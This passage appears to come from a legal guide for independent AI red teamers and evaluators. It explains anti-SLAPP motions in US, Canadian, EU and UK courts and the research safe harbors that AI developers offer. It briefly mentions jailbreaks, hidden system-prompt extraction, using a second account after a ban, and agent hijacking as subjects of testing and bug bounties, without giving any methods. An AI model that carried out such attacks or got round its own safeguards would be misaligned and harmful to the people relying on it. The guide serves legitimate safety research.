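The nonprofit could then ask the developer for the prompts and grading rules behind the 3% figure. If the two tests turn out to have measured different things, the nonprofit can replace "the developer's safety figure is false" with an explanation of the difference and keep its 31% result. That would take a few hours and remove the developer's best defamation claim. If the developer refuses to provide any details, it would have a harder time arguing later that the nonprofit ignored the truth.

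The correction would not settle the complaint about the second account. A media liability policy might pay for a lawyer to defend the report but exclude that complaint. If the nonprofit had no policy when the letter arrived, it would probably have to pay for both defences or find someone to defend it for free.

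## Anti-SLAPP laws: how they end a suit early and where they fail

A nonprofit that can't afford a full defence benefits most from ending a lawsuit in its first months. A SLAPP, or strategic lawsuit against public participation, is a suit that punishes or deters speech on a public matter. Forty US states have laws against such suits. Most of these laws let the defendant file an anti-SLAPP motion, an early request to dismiss the suit, and make the plaintiff pay the defendant's legal fees if the motion succeeds. The motion works well against a weak defamation claim but doesn't work against a CFAA claim in federal court, and a developer can sometimes avoid it by choosing where to sue.

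### A California motion, step by step

An evaluator sued in California has 60 days after receiving the complaint to file an anti-SLAPP motion, or longer if the judge allows it, according to the California Supreme Court's *Newport Harbor Ventures, LLC v. Morris Cerullo World Evangelism*. The court should hold a hearing within 30 days of the motion, unless its calendar is too full.

California's *Code of Civil Procedure section 425.16* stops all discovery from when the evaluator files an anti-SLAPP motion until the judge rules on it. During that time, the developer can't demand drafts, grading notes or staff messages, though the judge can allow discovery of specific evidence if the developer shows good cause.

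The evaluator must then show that the claim arises from protected speech on a public issue. Comments on controversial economic and social questions qualify, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, but a California court excluded statements about a person who was not in the public eye. Findings about the safety of a chatbot with millions of users should qualify easily, but a private report to one client might not. In *FilmOn v. DoubleVerify* (2019), DoubleVerify had sent advertisers confidential reports that labelled FilmOn's websites as containing adult content and copyright infringement. The California Supreme Court held that the statute did not protect the reports because they went privately to paying clients and added nothing to public debate.

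The "arises from" requirement is harder to meet when the claim is about testing. The protected activity must itself be the wrong the developer alleges, not just background to it. In a defamation suit, that wrong is publishing the report, but in a contract suit it may be entering forbidden prompts or using a second account. The evaluator then has to argue that testing is a necessary part of publishing the results. Judge Breyer accepted a similar argument about data gathering when he dismissed X's suit against CCDH.

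If the evaluator gets this far, the developer must show a probability of winning. This is easier than it sounds, because the judge assumes that the developer's evidence is true and asks only whether the claim has minimal merit. But the developer can't rely on the allegations in its complaint as evidence. In a defamation suit, a developer that is a public figure also needs some evidence of actual malice, which is usually in files that the developer can't yet demand.

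An evaluator that wins the motion is entitled to its legal fees, including the cost of working out how much the developer owes and of defending the ruling on appeal. The developer still owes these fees if it drops the suit just before the hearing. If the evaluator loses the motion, it pays the developer's fees only if the motion was frivolous or meant solely to cause delay. In state court, either side can appeal the ruling immediately.

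### Sharper Image v. Consumers Union

*Consumer Reports* reviewed the Ionic Breeze, a silent air purifier sold by the retailer Sharper Image, in February 2002 and October 2003, and found it ineffective. Ionic Breeze products made up 16% of the retailer's sales in 2001, according to Parloff (2004). Sharper Image sued in a federal court in San Francisco in September 2003, alleging that the magazine had used bad test procedures and deliberately published falsehoods. The magazine's publisher filed an anti-SLAPP motion the next month.

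Judge Maxine Chesney granted the motion in November 2004. She found that Sharper Image had not shown a reasonable probability that any of the disputed statements was false, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Libel suit over Sharper Image product review dismissed* (2004). That was enough to end the case, so she did not consider malice. Sharper Image withdrew its appeal and paid $525,000 towards Consumers Union's fees and costs, according to Boehland's *Sharper Image Drops Lawsuit Against Consumers Union* (2005). The suit revealed that the retailer had been paying a researcher $6,000 a month for work that supported sales of the purifier.

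A developer would need to do more than list flaws in an evaluator's method. If it reran the evaluator's 1,000 prompts on the same version of the model and found a compliance rate of 4% instead of 31%, it would have the kind of evidence that Sharper Image lacked.

The ruling took about fourteen months, far longer than the statute's timetable suggests. Suzuki's case against the same publisher took much longer still and ended without reimbursement for the publisher, though Suzuki also had much stronger evidence.

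### When a commercial evaluator can't use the motion

Companies soon began using California's law against their critics. The Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine, a nonprofit, sued the meat producer Tyson Foods over allegedly deceptive statements about its chicken, and a trial judge threw out four of the group's claims on an anti-SLAPP motion. While the group was appealing, a new exemption for claims against sellers took effect, and the California Court of Appeal held that Tyson could not use the motion to defend statements about its own goods.

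The exemption applies to defendants whose main business is selling goods or services. It covers factual statements about their own or a competitor's business or products. The defendant must have made the statements to promote sales or while delivering the product, and must have aimed them at customers or people who influence customers.

This exemption is unlikely to affect a university lab. A consultancy that sells red teaming is selling a service, but it might not compete with the developer it criticises. In *Simpson Strong-Tie v. Gore* (2010), a lawyer looking for clients advertised that owners of decks built with certain companies' screws might have legal claims, and one of the companies sued him. The California Supreme Court let him use the anti-SLAPP motion because he was not talking about his own business or a competitor's. By the same reasoning, a consultancy that does not compete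 with a chatbot's developer could use the motion to defend a finding about the chatbot, even if the finding helped it win clients.

A developer that publishes its rival's failure rate in a sales brochure could not use the motion. A company selling safety filters probably couldn't either if it told customers that a developer's built-in filter lets through 31% of forbidden requests, because the two filters compete. The exemption takes away only the early motion and the fees. The defendant keeps all its First Amendment defences, as Swager noted about Tyson.

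### Forty state laws with different strengths

Keating, Knowles-Gardner and Greenberg (2025) counted 38 states with anti-SLAPP laws, plus the District of Columbia, in August 2025 (*Anti-SLAPP Statutes*). Michigan and South Dakota have since passed their first, bringing the total to 40 states. The News/Media Alliance also puts the total at 40 (*Missouri Strengthens Anti-SLAPP Protections, Adopts UPEPA Model*), although Crolla (2026) counted 39 in an April 2026 memo to Wyoming legislators (*Topic Summary*). The states without one include North Carolina, where the scientist Susan Schiffman had to defend her remarks about Splenda.

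Seventeen states have adopted a version of the Uniform Public Expression Protection Act, a model law that the Uniform Law Commission published in 2020. Missouri became the latest in July 2026, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Latest Developments*. The model law freezes the whole case, not just discovery, while the judge considers the defendant's anti-SLAPP motion. The plaintiff must produce evidence for every element of its claim. Even if it does, the defendant can win by showing that the claim fails as a matter of law. A defendant who wins the motion recovers legal fees, and one who loses can appeal immediately.

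Washington State's supreme court struck down the state's earlier anti-SLAPP law in 2015 because it violated the right to a jury trial by letting judges decide disputed facts in cases that were not frivolous. Minnesota's supreme court also ruled against that state's first law. The uniform act avoids the problem by using the tests that judges already apply when they end ordinary cases before trial, and both states have since adopted it.

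The uniform act has its own exception for sellers, which may be wider than California's. As Crolla describes it, the exception covers communications related to the seller's own sale of goods or services and does not mention competitors. A consultancy that used the 31% figure in a pitch to prospective clients might therefore lose protection in Washington that it would keep in California.

Other states' laws are weaker or work differently. New Mexico's protects only speech addressed to a government body. In Arizona, the defendant has to offer evidence that the plaintiff sued largely to deter or punish the exercise of a constitutional right, while a California defendant doesn't have to prove motive. Texas narrowed its law in 2019, excluding some trade secret claims against employees and independent contractors, which could leave a contracted evaluator unprotected.

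New York's anti-SLAPP law is unusual in requiring plaintiffs, even private companies, to prove actual malice in any covered case about a matter of public interest. An evaluator that made a careless mistake about an obscure developer could lose under ordinary defamation law but win under New York's.

Anti-SLAPP laws rarely help someone who has only received a subpoena, because they let a defendant challenge a claim, and a subpoena isn't one. OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and The Midas Project but never sued them, so they had no claim to challenge. Virginia's law is an exception because a judge who cancels a subpoena under it can award legal fees, though the law provides no special procedure for ending a lawsuit early.

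### Why federal court weakens the protection

State anti-SLAPP laws don't defeat federal claims in federal court. The Ninth Circuit has held that California's anti-SLAPP motion applies only to state-law claims, so an evaluator has to use the ordinary federal rules to fight claims under the CFAA, Section 1201 or the Lanham Act. An evaluator that defeats those claims has no right under the California statute to recover its legal fees for doing so.

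A weak claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act can be useful to a developer even if it eventually fails. If the developer and the evaluator are both Californians, they normally have to litigate a state-law dispute in state court. By adding a federal claim, the developer can bring the whole dispute into federal court, where an anti-SLAPP motion is weaker or unavailable.

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether anti-SLAPP laws apply in federal court even to state claims. A federal court deciding a state defamation claim uses state law for the rights involved but federal rules for the procedure. Under those rules, a judge first asks whether the complaint would make out a plausible claim if its allegations were true. After both sides have gathered evidence, the judge asks whether there is a real factual dispute for a jury. The courts that reject anti-SLAPP motions reason that a state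 can't require plaintiffs to offer proof between those two stages.

The Reporters Committee lists five federal appeals courts that have refused to apply anti-SLAPP laws. They cover New York and two neighbouring states, Texas and other parts of the South, several western states including Colorado, and Washington, D.C. The appeals court for most of New England has applied Maine's law, and the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, applies parts of that state's law. The Supreme Court has not settled the disagreement.

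Federal courts that refuse to apply state anti-SLAPP laws have a reasonable argument about procedure, but their refusal encourages plaintiffs to shop for a court. A developer can bring the same defamation claim in a New York state court, where it might have to pay the evaluator's legal fees, or in a nearby federal court, where it probably won't. Federal courts are supposed to avoid such differences from state courts.

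The anti-SLAPP motion has already become less effective in California's federal courts. If the evaluator argues that the complaint is legally inadequate, the judge applies the usual federal test for a complaint. If the evaluator argues that the developer lacks evidence, the judge must give the developer a chance to gather some. An evaluator who wants to keep its messages private should therefore challenge the complaint's legal adequacy and avoid offering its own evidence.

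### Gopher Media v. Melone

Until October 2025, a defendant who lost an anti-SLAPP motion in a California federal court could appeal immediately under a 2003 Ninth Circuit ruling, *Batzel v. Smith*. In *Gopher Media LLC v. Melone* (Murguia, Bennett and Bress, 2025), an eleven-judge panel unanimously overruled *Batzel*. Federal courts normally allow an appeal only when a case is over, except for orders that are completely separate from the merits and that an appeals court could not effectively review later. The judges held that the denial of an anti-SLAPP motion does not qualify for this exception because the motion depends heavily on whether the plaintiff has a good case.

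*No Fast SLAPP for This Gopher* (Ball, Melcher and colleagues) explains that an evaluator who loses the motion must now wait for the end of the case or persuade both the trial judge and the Ninth Circuit to allow an early appeal. By the end of the case, the evaluator will already have paid for discovery and perhaps a trial, the expenses the law was meant to prevent. The ruling also removes a tactic that some defendants abused, since an appeal with little chance of success could stall a valid claim for a year or more.

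The panel assumed, without deciding, that California's law still applies in federal court. Four of the eleven judges wanted to hold that it doesn't apply at all. They argued that earlier rulings had left the fee award as "all that really remains" of the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ninth Circuit Takes Sting Out of California Anti-SLAPP Law Again*. The fee award may be the part that a small nonprofit needs most. If the Ninth Circuit adopts the four judges' view in a later case, evaluators sued in federal courts across the western states will lose that too.

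### Where the developer sues

X sued CCDH in a federal court in San Francisco, so the nonprofit could use California's anti-SLAPP law. X sued Media Matters in a federal court in Fort Worth, Texas. Media Matters could not use the Texas anti-SLAPP law because the federal appeals court there had already held that the law doesn't apply in federal court.

A forum clause in the developer's terms, which the evaluator accepts before testing, can determine whether an anti-SLAPP law applies. xAI's terms require disputes to be heard in Texas, where state courts apply the state's anti-SLAPP law but federal courts don't. A clause that names California is usually better for the evaluator, but only if it covers the claim. A clause limited to disputes "under this agreement" might not cover defamation, while one that includes any claim "relating to" the service probably would.

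Arbitration can remove anti-SLAPP protection. In 2006 a California appeals court held that the state's anti-SLAPP statute doesn't apply to claims in arbitration. OpenAI's consumer terms require arbitration for most disputes, which gives evaluators another reason to opt out within the 30-day window.

An evaluator sued in state court may have the right to move the case to federal court. It should check the local anti-SLAPP law first, because moving the case could mean losing the pause on discovery, the right to an immediate appeal and the recovery of its legal fees.

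### Proctorio v. Linkletter

Ian Linkletter was a learning technology specialist at the University of British Columbia, which used Proctorio's exam-monitoring software. He thought the software harmed students and said so on Twitter. In August 2020 he set up a test course with no students, registered himself as its instructor and opened Proctorio's help pages. He then shared links to seven training videos that the company had posted on YouTube without listing them publicly.

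Proctorio sued on September 1, alleging breach of confidence, copyright infringement and bypassing a technical lock, but not defamation. The next day, without notifying Linkletter, Proctorio obtained an order that stopped him from sharing its material. In October, Linkletter applied to have the case dismissed under British Columbia's anti-SLAPP act.

Under the act, once the defendant shows that the case arises from expression on a matter of public interest, the plaintiff must show grounds to believe that its claim has substantial merit and that the defendant has no valid defence. The plaintiff must also show that it suffered harm serious enough to outweigh the public interest in protecting the expression. If the harm is slight, a Canadian judge can therefore dismiss even a claim that would probably succeed, which a California judge can't do. A successful defendant normally recovers all its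 legal costs, according to BLG's *SLAPP-back* (2023).

Linkletter lost most of his application in March 2022. The judge dismissed the claim about technical locks and one copyright claim over a screenshot, but let Proctorio continue with the rest. Justice Fenlon upheld that decision for the province's Court of Appeal in *Linkletter v. Proctorio, Incorporated* (2023). She agreed that the links were confidential even though much of the information in the videos was available elsewhere. Linkletter had also encouraged others to sign up as instructors using "a computer you can torch", which suggested he knew Proctorio wanted to keep the material private.

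There was little evidence of harm, and the lower court judge thought the risk of students learning to cheat or competitors copying the software was only theoretical. But he also considered Linkletter's interest in sharing these particular videos weak, because Linkletter could criticise Proctorio just as forcefully without them. That reasoning underestimates how much evidence adds to criticism, since readers have more reason to believe a claim about software after watching the company explain how it works.

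On January 11, 2024, the Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear a further appeal in *Ian Linkletter v. Proctorio, Incorporated* and ordered Linkletter to pay costs. The application to end the case early had taken more than three years, and Proctorio could still take its remaining claims to trial. Linkletter's *Stand Against Proctorio's SLAPP* (2022) attributes part of the delay to Proctorio's appeal of a ruling on evidence, which the courts had to deal with before the dismissal application.

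A red teamer who publishes a chatbot's full hidden instructions would take a risk much like Linkletter's. Quoting only the two sentences that tell the model to recommend a sponsor's product would make the same point and be much easier to defend.

### The EU and the UK

The EU adopted an anti-SLAPP directive in April 2024, partly in response to the murder of Daphne Caruana Galizia, a Maltese journalist who was facing dozens of libel suits when she died. Member states had until May 7, 2026 to put it into national law. Under the directive, courts must be able to dismiss manifestly unfounded claims early, and the claimant has to show that its claim is not manifestly unfounded. Courts can also make the claimant put up money for the defendant's costs and penalise the claimant for bringing an abusive case.

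The directive covers only civil cases with cross-border implications. A suit by an American developer against a German nonprofit in Berlin meets that condition because the two sides are based in different countries. A suit by a French developer against a French nonprofit in Paris over a test carried out in France may not, although national governments can choose to cover such cases too.

The EU's anti-SLAPP directive also gives EU evaluators some protection from suits outside the EU. If an American developer wins an abusive case in the United States, a court in the evaluator's country must refuse to enforce the judgment, and the evaluator can claim compensation at home. But a directive doesn't normally bind private parties until a country passes a law to implement it. Governments often miss the deadline for doing this, so an evaluator sued in an EU country has to check whether that country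 has passed its law.

Britain's protection is much narrower. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 provides for early dismissal in England and Wales only when the speech concerns economic crime, such as fraud or money laundering, and leaves the procedure to court rules. A wider bill failed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. The Act would not cover an evaluator's report that a chatbot gives instructions for making weapons. It might cover a claim that a developer deceived investors about its safety tests, but that accusation is far riskier to defend in an English court.

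### The case for these laws and the main objection

The strongest reason for anti-SLAPP laws is that a bad lawsuit can succeed without reaching a verdict. The Institute for Free Speech, which campaigns for such laws and published the report by Keating and colleagues, estimates that defeating a typical meritless defamation suit costs $39,000, more than half of The Midas Project's income for a year. Keating and colleagues also argue that the prospect of a fee award makes lawyers more willing to represent people who can't pay them. This may help evaluators even more than the early hearing does.

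The main objection is that the plaintiff has to show its evidence before it has had a chance to collect any. *You just got SLAPPed; What now?* (Boyer and Persoff, 2016) points out that the plaintiff must do this within months of filing, usually without discovery. That can be unfair to a developer whose critic rigged a test. The best proof might be a message saying "drop the runs where it refused", which the developer can't get while discovery is paused. If Suzuki had faced the same restriction, it might have struggled to get the test videotape.

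The objection that pausing discovery denies plaintiffs the evidence they need is weaker for AI developers than for most other plaintiffs. A developer may have a log of every prompt an evaluator sent and every answer its model gave, so it can check a count of compliant answers without the evaluator's files. A car maker can't easily reconstruct what happened on somebody else's test track. But the developer can't tell from its logs what the evaluator believed, and it has no logs if the evaluator ran downloaded weights on its own machines. In those cases, a judge should allow a narrow discovery request, perhaps for the grading notes and any messages about the disputed sentence. California's good-cause exception already permits this.

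Developers can use these laws too. If a developer publicly calls an evaluator's work fraudulent and the evaluator sues for defamation, the developer can file an anti-SLAPP motion and ask for its fees. The exemption for sellers might block the motion if the developer made the statement to customers in defense of its own product.

### The example report in three courts

Suppose the developer sues the nonprofit over its 31% result, its statement that "the developer's safety figure is false", and its second account. A California state court, a state court where no anti-SLAPP law exists, and a federal court in California would each treat these claims differently.

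| Claim | California state court | State court with no anti-SLAPP law | Federal court in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation and trade libel over "31%" | Motion should succeed if the logs support the count | Probably continues into discovery | Motion available, though discovery may come first |
| Defamation and trade libel over "false" | Motion should succeed unless the developer already has evidence of actual malice | Developer can search the nonprofit's messages for that evidence | Motion may succeed if the complaint gives no plausible sign of actual malice |
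| Breach of contract | May survive for the cost of staff time | May survive for the cost of staff time | May survive for the cost of staff time |
| CFAA and Section 1201 | Developer would normally file in federal court | Developer would normally file in federal court | Motion not available |

The discovery pause can matter a lot for the sentence about the "false" figure. Suppose a staff member at the nonprofit had written in a message before publication that the developer "probably used easier prompts". In the California state court, the developer would have to answer the motion without knowing about the message, and would probably lose. In a state with no anti-SLAPP law, the developer could demand the nonprofit's messages and find it.

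The contract claim is the hardest to end early in any of the three courts. The nonprofit broke the usage policy, and the $8,000 that the developer spent on two engineers may be enough to give the claim minimal merit. A California judge might let that smaller claim continue but strike the demand for the $20 million contract, because that loss came from the publication.

If the motion defeats only some of the claims, the nonprofit recovers only part of its legal fees. Suppose its lawyers charge $100,000 for the motion and spend four fifths of their time on the defamation and trade libel claims. If those claims fail and the contract claim survives, the developer might owe about $80,000. The nonprofit would still have to pay the other $20,000, plus the cost of defending the contract claim. In a state with no anti-SLAPP law, it would normally have to pay all its own legal fees even if it defeated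 every claim.

In federal court, the developer's best way to avoid the anti-SLAPP motion is a CFAA claim over the second account. The nonprofit would have to fight that claim under the ordinary rules, and the claim might survive if the developer had sent the nonprofit a clear written ban. The nonprofit could then face discovery about the second account even after the judge had dismissed every claim about the report. If the developer's terms sent the case to a federal court in Texas instead, the nonprofit could not use an anti-SLAPP motion against any of the claims.

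## The safe harbor that researchers asked developers to promise

An anti-SLAPP motion can't defeat a CFAA claim in federal court or reopen a closed account. A developer could prevent both problems by offering safe harbors for good-faith research. A legal safe harbor is a promise or rule that research meeting stated conditions will not lead to legal action. A technical safe harbor is a promise that such research will not lead to account suspension. In March 2024 a group of researchers asked the leading AI companies for both.

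### From software bugs to chatbots

Software companies have made the legal promise for years. Many publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets rules for how outsiders may test their systems and report what they find. Some also run a bug bounty, which pays for useful reports. GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software code, treats research that follows its bounty rules as authorized under the CFAA and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. It promises not to sue researchers or report them to the police for accidental or good-faith violations, and gives them a limited exemption from its site policies.

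Researchers learned to read such promises closely. In 2017 the drone maker DJI announced a bug bounty before it had published full rules. Kevin Finisterre, a security researcher, told the company that it had left private keys to its servers exposed online. DJI offered him $30,000, but its lawyers sent him a letter citing the CFAA. He thought the agreement they wanted him to sign did not protect him, so he turned down the money and published his account.

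Social media researchers sought a safe harbor next. In 2018 the Knight First Amendment Institute asked Facebook to add an exception to its terms for journalists and researchers who collected data in the public interest. Facebook considered the request for months and then refused, arguing that it couldn't tell who was collecting data in good faith.

The institute then drafted a law. In *A Safe Harbor for Platform Research* (2022), Alex Abdo and four co-authors proposed that Congress bar civil claims and criminal charges over collecting certain data from social media platforms. A project would qualify if it aimed to inform the public about a matter of public concern, protected users' privacy and did not materially burden the platform. Anyone could rely on the law, with or without a university post, and a court would decide whether the project met the conditions. The institute was representing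 the Ad Observatory researchers against Facebook at the time, so it was not a neutral party. The draft would not have helped someone testing a chatbot, because it defined a platform as a service where users interact publicly with each other.

The 2024 paper by Longpre and colleagues adopted the idea of protecting researchers based on their conduct rather than their credentials, but asked companies to offer that protection voluntarily. Its 23 authors included Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney had banned twice. The group had emailed OpenAI to ask what research its usage policy allowed, and got no reply.

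Signers of an open letter released with the paper asked for a legal safe harbor that would "indemnify" good-faith research, and for independent reviewers to handle researchers' applications for access, according to DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024). More than 350 people signed, according to a memo published by the Federation of American Scientists that June. Leading AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, but few had kept the promise, according to the memo.

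### What each side would promise

In the model wording, the developer promises not to threaten or bring "any legal action" against anyone who does good-faith research and follows its vulnerability disclosure policy. It also promises not to claim that the researcher bypassed technical locks in violation of Section 1201, and to treat the research as authorized access under the CFAA and similar state laws. It waives any part of its terms of service or usage policy that would forbid the research, but only for that purpose. If somebody else takes legal action against the researcher, the developer will take steps to make it known that the researcher acted in good faith.

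Under the technical safe harbor, the developer promises to make all reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for such research. It may not use possible harm to the company as a reason to limit research. It must offer an access programme with independent and timely review, let suspended researchers appeal, and reinstate those it wrongly suspended.

Researchers would have to test only the systems the policy covers, avoid disrupting them, and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and longer if publishing them would break the law. If they came across other people's private data, they would have to stop, report it and delete every copy. This rule protects the people whose data leaked, but it could leave an evaluator unable to prove its finding. Before deleting anything, the evaluator should agree with the developer in writing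 on what it saw.

The proposed safe harbor differs from older ones mainly in the research it covers. Security policies typically protect someone who breaks into an account or a server. Longpre and colleagues wanted to protect tests of any model behaviour, including whatever the usage policy prohibits, such as producing hate speech or instructions for making weapons.

The researchers also insisted that the company should not have "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic both reserved that power in their policies at the time. A company embarrassed by a finding would then decide whether the researcher deserved protection, and the researcher would learn the answer only after doing the work. Under the proposal, a researcher who got sued could show a court that they had followed the rules.

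Courts are too slow to decide on suspended accounts, so the researchers suggested two other methods. In one, universities or nonprofits would vet evaluators and give them access through the institution's own API keys. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on social media data. The vetting organisation would be responsible for any misuse under its keys, which might make it reluctant to approve the riskiest tests.

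Under the other approach, researchers would register their plans before testing, giving their names, API key, institution, timeline and the sensitive topics they planned to test. If the developer's systems flagged an account, staff would check whether it belonged to a recognised research institution, whether the forbidden prompts matched the plan, and whether the researcher had broken the disclosure rules. A researcher who still lost the account could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a decision in perhaps 30 days.

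The check on institutions is hard to reconcile with the principle of protecting conduct rather than credentials. Southen, an artist without a laboratory, would probably have failed it. The proposal was meant to include nonprofits with a record of trusted research, but a new nonprofit has no record. Abdo and his co-authors avoided this problem by leaving all such decisions to a court, though their proposed law would not have required platforms to restore anyone's account.

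### Seven companies in early 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers. The table gives their findings on legal protection and on appeals against suspension.

| Developer | Legal safe harbor in early 2024 | Appeals process found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and, from late January, some safety research | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research, at the company's sole discretion | No |
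| Meta | Security research, at the company's sole discretion | No |
| Cohere | Adversarial testing allowed, but no explicit legal promise | No |
| Google | None | No |
| Inflection | None | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | Yes |

The proposal's authors knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, most often at Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers can't check how many of the suspensions were mistakes.

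OpenAI's entry in the table is partly a result of the paper. After reading an early draft, the company made a real concession by extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". It had excluded the content of prompts and responses from its first bug bounty in 2023, arguing that safety problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as TechTarget reported. But the word "academic" left journalists and small nonprofits unsure whether the new promise covered them.

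Cohere's policy permitted "adversarial attacks" on its API but required users to report any forbidden output immediately and use it only to document the results responsibly. In a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, eight of the paper's authors counted Cohere and OpenAI as the two exceptions among the seven, but noted that both policies were ambiguous.

A year later Stanford HAI still described the seven developers as offering no comprehensive protection.

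### Reporting flaws, and HackerOne's standard wording

A safe harbor that requires researchers to report flaws is little use if they can't find out where to send the report. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and a larger group, proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes that cover safety as well as security, and a way to pass a report to every company it affects. The group again asked developers for legal protection.

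Some of the same people then built the form, which Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *FLARE-AI*. They examined 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, often works on several companies' models, but a researcher who found one had to fill in a different form for each company. FLARE-AI lets a researcher send one report to several recipients, but it does not protect the researcher from any of them.

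HackerOne has supplied standard legal wording. It introduced its Gold Standard Safe Harbor for security research in 2022 and announced a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on January 20, 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). The AI version is close to the legal safe harbor that researchers had asked for in 2024. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support researchers if a third party pursues them. The safe harbor applies only to AI systems that the company owns or controls.

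HackerOne's guidance also answers the objection to sole discretion. Under it, the company and the researcher should try to agree on whether the work was in good faith, and look to accepted research practice if they can't. The company can't withdraw the protection because of a later disagreement. But the guidance doesn't name a judge or arbitrator to settle disputes, so a company could still force the researcher to argue in court that the work was in good faith.

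HackerOne turns on its security safe harbor by default for new customers, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. In its January announcement, HackerOne did not name any company that had adopted the AI safe harbor. It listed Anthropic as a customer, but a company can be a customer without adopting the AI safe harbor. An evaluator can check whether a developer has adopted it by looking for the safe harbor badge on the developer's HackerOne page.

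Adopting the safe harbor does not change which systems and flaws a company's programme covers. A developer could display the badge while leaving jailbreaks out of scope, and a red teamer who relied on the badge alone would then be in a weak legal position.

### What the large developers offer in late 2026

OpenAI has gone furthest in public on safety research. In March 2026 it opened a bounty for safety and abuse problems that don't count as security flaws, including hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information about a model's reasoning, and ways of evading account bans (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI now invites reports of such leaks, although in 2024 it sent warnings to people who tried to extract that kind of reasoning. But ordinary jailbreaks, which are what most red teamers mainly work on, are out of scope except in private campaigns on subjects such as biological weapons. A separate OpenAI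 policy on security vulnerabilities also excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations, and directs people to other channels.

Longpre and colleagues found that Google accepts reports on three of the four kinds of prompt attack it recognises and sends complaints about harmful content elsewhere. They classified Anthropic's HackerOne channel as one for vulnerabilities. Their survey left out Meta, Microsoft and xAI. In 2024 Meta's promise covered privacy and security problems in Llama 2, such as extracting its training data, but not harmful answers. Microsoft's AI bounty, introduced in 2023, also focused on security flaws. Under xAI's 2025 usage policy, people could bypass safeguards only with the company's approval.

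These companies are fairly typical of the industry, and better than much of it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Companies seem much more willing to receive reports of attacks that hurt them than of answers that hurt their customers. Model extraction, which means copying a model by querying it, was in scope 90% of the time, while jailbreaking was in scope only 27% of the time and hallucination 17%.

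Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop described it in January 2026, defines good-faith research as testing for the "sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability. Researchers may do only what is "minimally required" to prove it exists. That limit makes sense for a server vulnerability, where one successful entry is proof and a second might do damage, but it suits statistical work badly. One forbidden answer proves that a model can fail, but an evaluator needs hundreds of attempts to measure how often it fails, and a developer could call all but the first unnecessary.

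Google and xAI decide for themselves which researchers to exempt from their usage policies, whereas the 2024 authors wanted an independent party to decide.

None of the six companies appears to have promised that independent reviewers will decide whether a suspended researcher gets an account back. Neither OpenAI's safety bounty announcement nor its coordinated disclosure page contains a promise about accounts or lawsuits, though the disclosure page refers researchers to the detailed bounty rules. The consumer terms of OpenAI and Anthropic still allow suspension on very broad grounds. OpenAI vets applicants for its network of red teamers, but it commissions their work, so they are closer to contracted evaluators.

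According to CyberScoop, Anthropic forbids researchers to disclose a vulnerability without "notice" from the company, yet the same policy supports their right to publish and asks only that they coordinate the timing. An evaluator would be wise to agree on a date in writing before relying on the policy's support for publication. *FLARE-AI* records a route to public disclosure for Anthropic's and Google's channels and for OpenAI's security bounty, but not for OpenAI's form for reporting harmful content, which a red teamer with a list of dangerous answers is most likely to use.

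Ninety days is a long time to hold back a finding about a chatbot, because the developer may have replaced the model by then. But if the finding includes a prompt that reliably extracts weapon instructions, the delay gives the developer time to fix the flaw before thousands of people try the prompt. It would be better for the evaluator to immediately publish how often the model complied with harmful requests and hold back only the working prompts, if the policy's definition of vulnerability details allows it.

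### Whether the promise would hold up

No American court appears to have ruled on an AI developer's safe harbor. The part about the CFAA is probably the most reliable, because it doesn't need to be a contract to take effect. A developer that publicly calls this research authorized has given permission for it. The same statement should help a defendant in a criminal CFAA case, since the prosecutor must prove the access was unauthorized. But the developer's permission is no defense to a charge of generating illegal images.

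The promise not to sue could become a contract if the researcher accepts it by following the rules. In return, the developer gets a private report and time to fix the flaw. A researcher who discovered the policy only after finishing the test would struggle to argue that they had accepted it. HackerOne tries to avoid this problem by recommending protection for all good-faith research, whether or not the researcher agreed to terms beforehand.

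Even without a contract, a court can enforce a promise if someone reasonably relied on it and it would be unjust to let the other side break it. The evaluator's best evidence would be a dated copy of the policy, saved before sending the first prompt, and records showing that the evaluator followed every condition. HackerOne calls its statement a "binding commitment", which would help show that reliance was reasonable, though a court would decide that for itself.

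A sole discretion clause weakens both arguments, because a company that can withhold protection whenever it chooses has arguably promised nothing. Courts in many states require a party with discretion under a contract to use it honestly, so a developer that admitted the research was careful and sued anyway might still lose. But few small nonprofits could afford to prove this in court.

Terms of service often include a clause making them the whole agreement between the company and the user, and a developer might argue that this clause overrides a waiver posted elsewhere on its website. Researchers would be much safer if developers put the waiver in the terms themselves.

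A developer can generally withdraw the promise for future research by changing the policy. It would have more trouble withdrawing the promise from someone who had already relied on it to finish a test, and HackerOne's guidance rules that out. A policy change partway through a study is harder to judge. The evaluator should assume that the old promise covers the work done before the change and ask for written permission before continuing.

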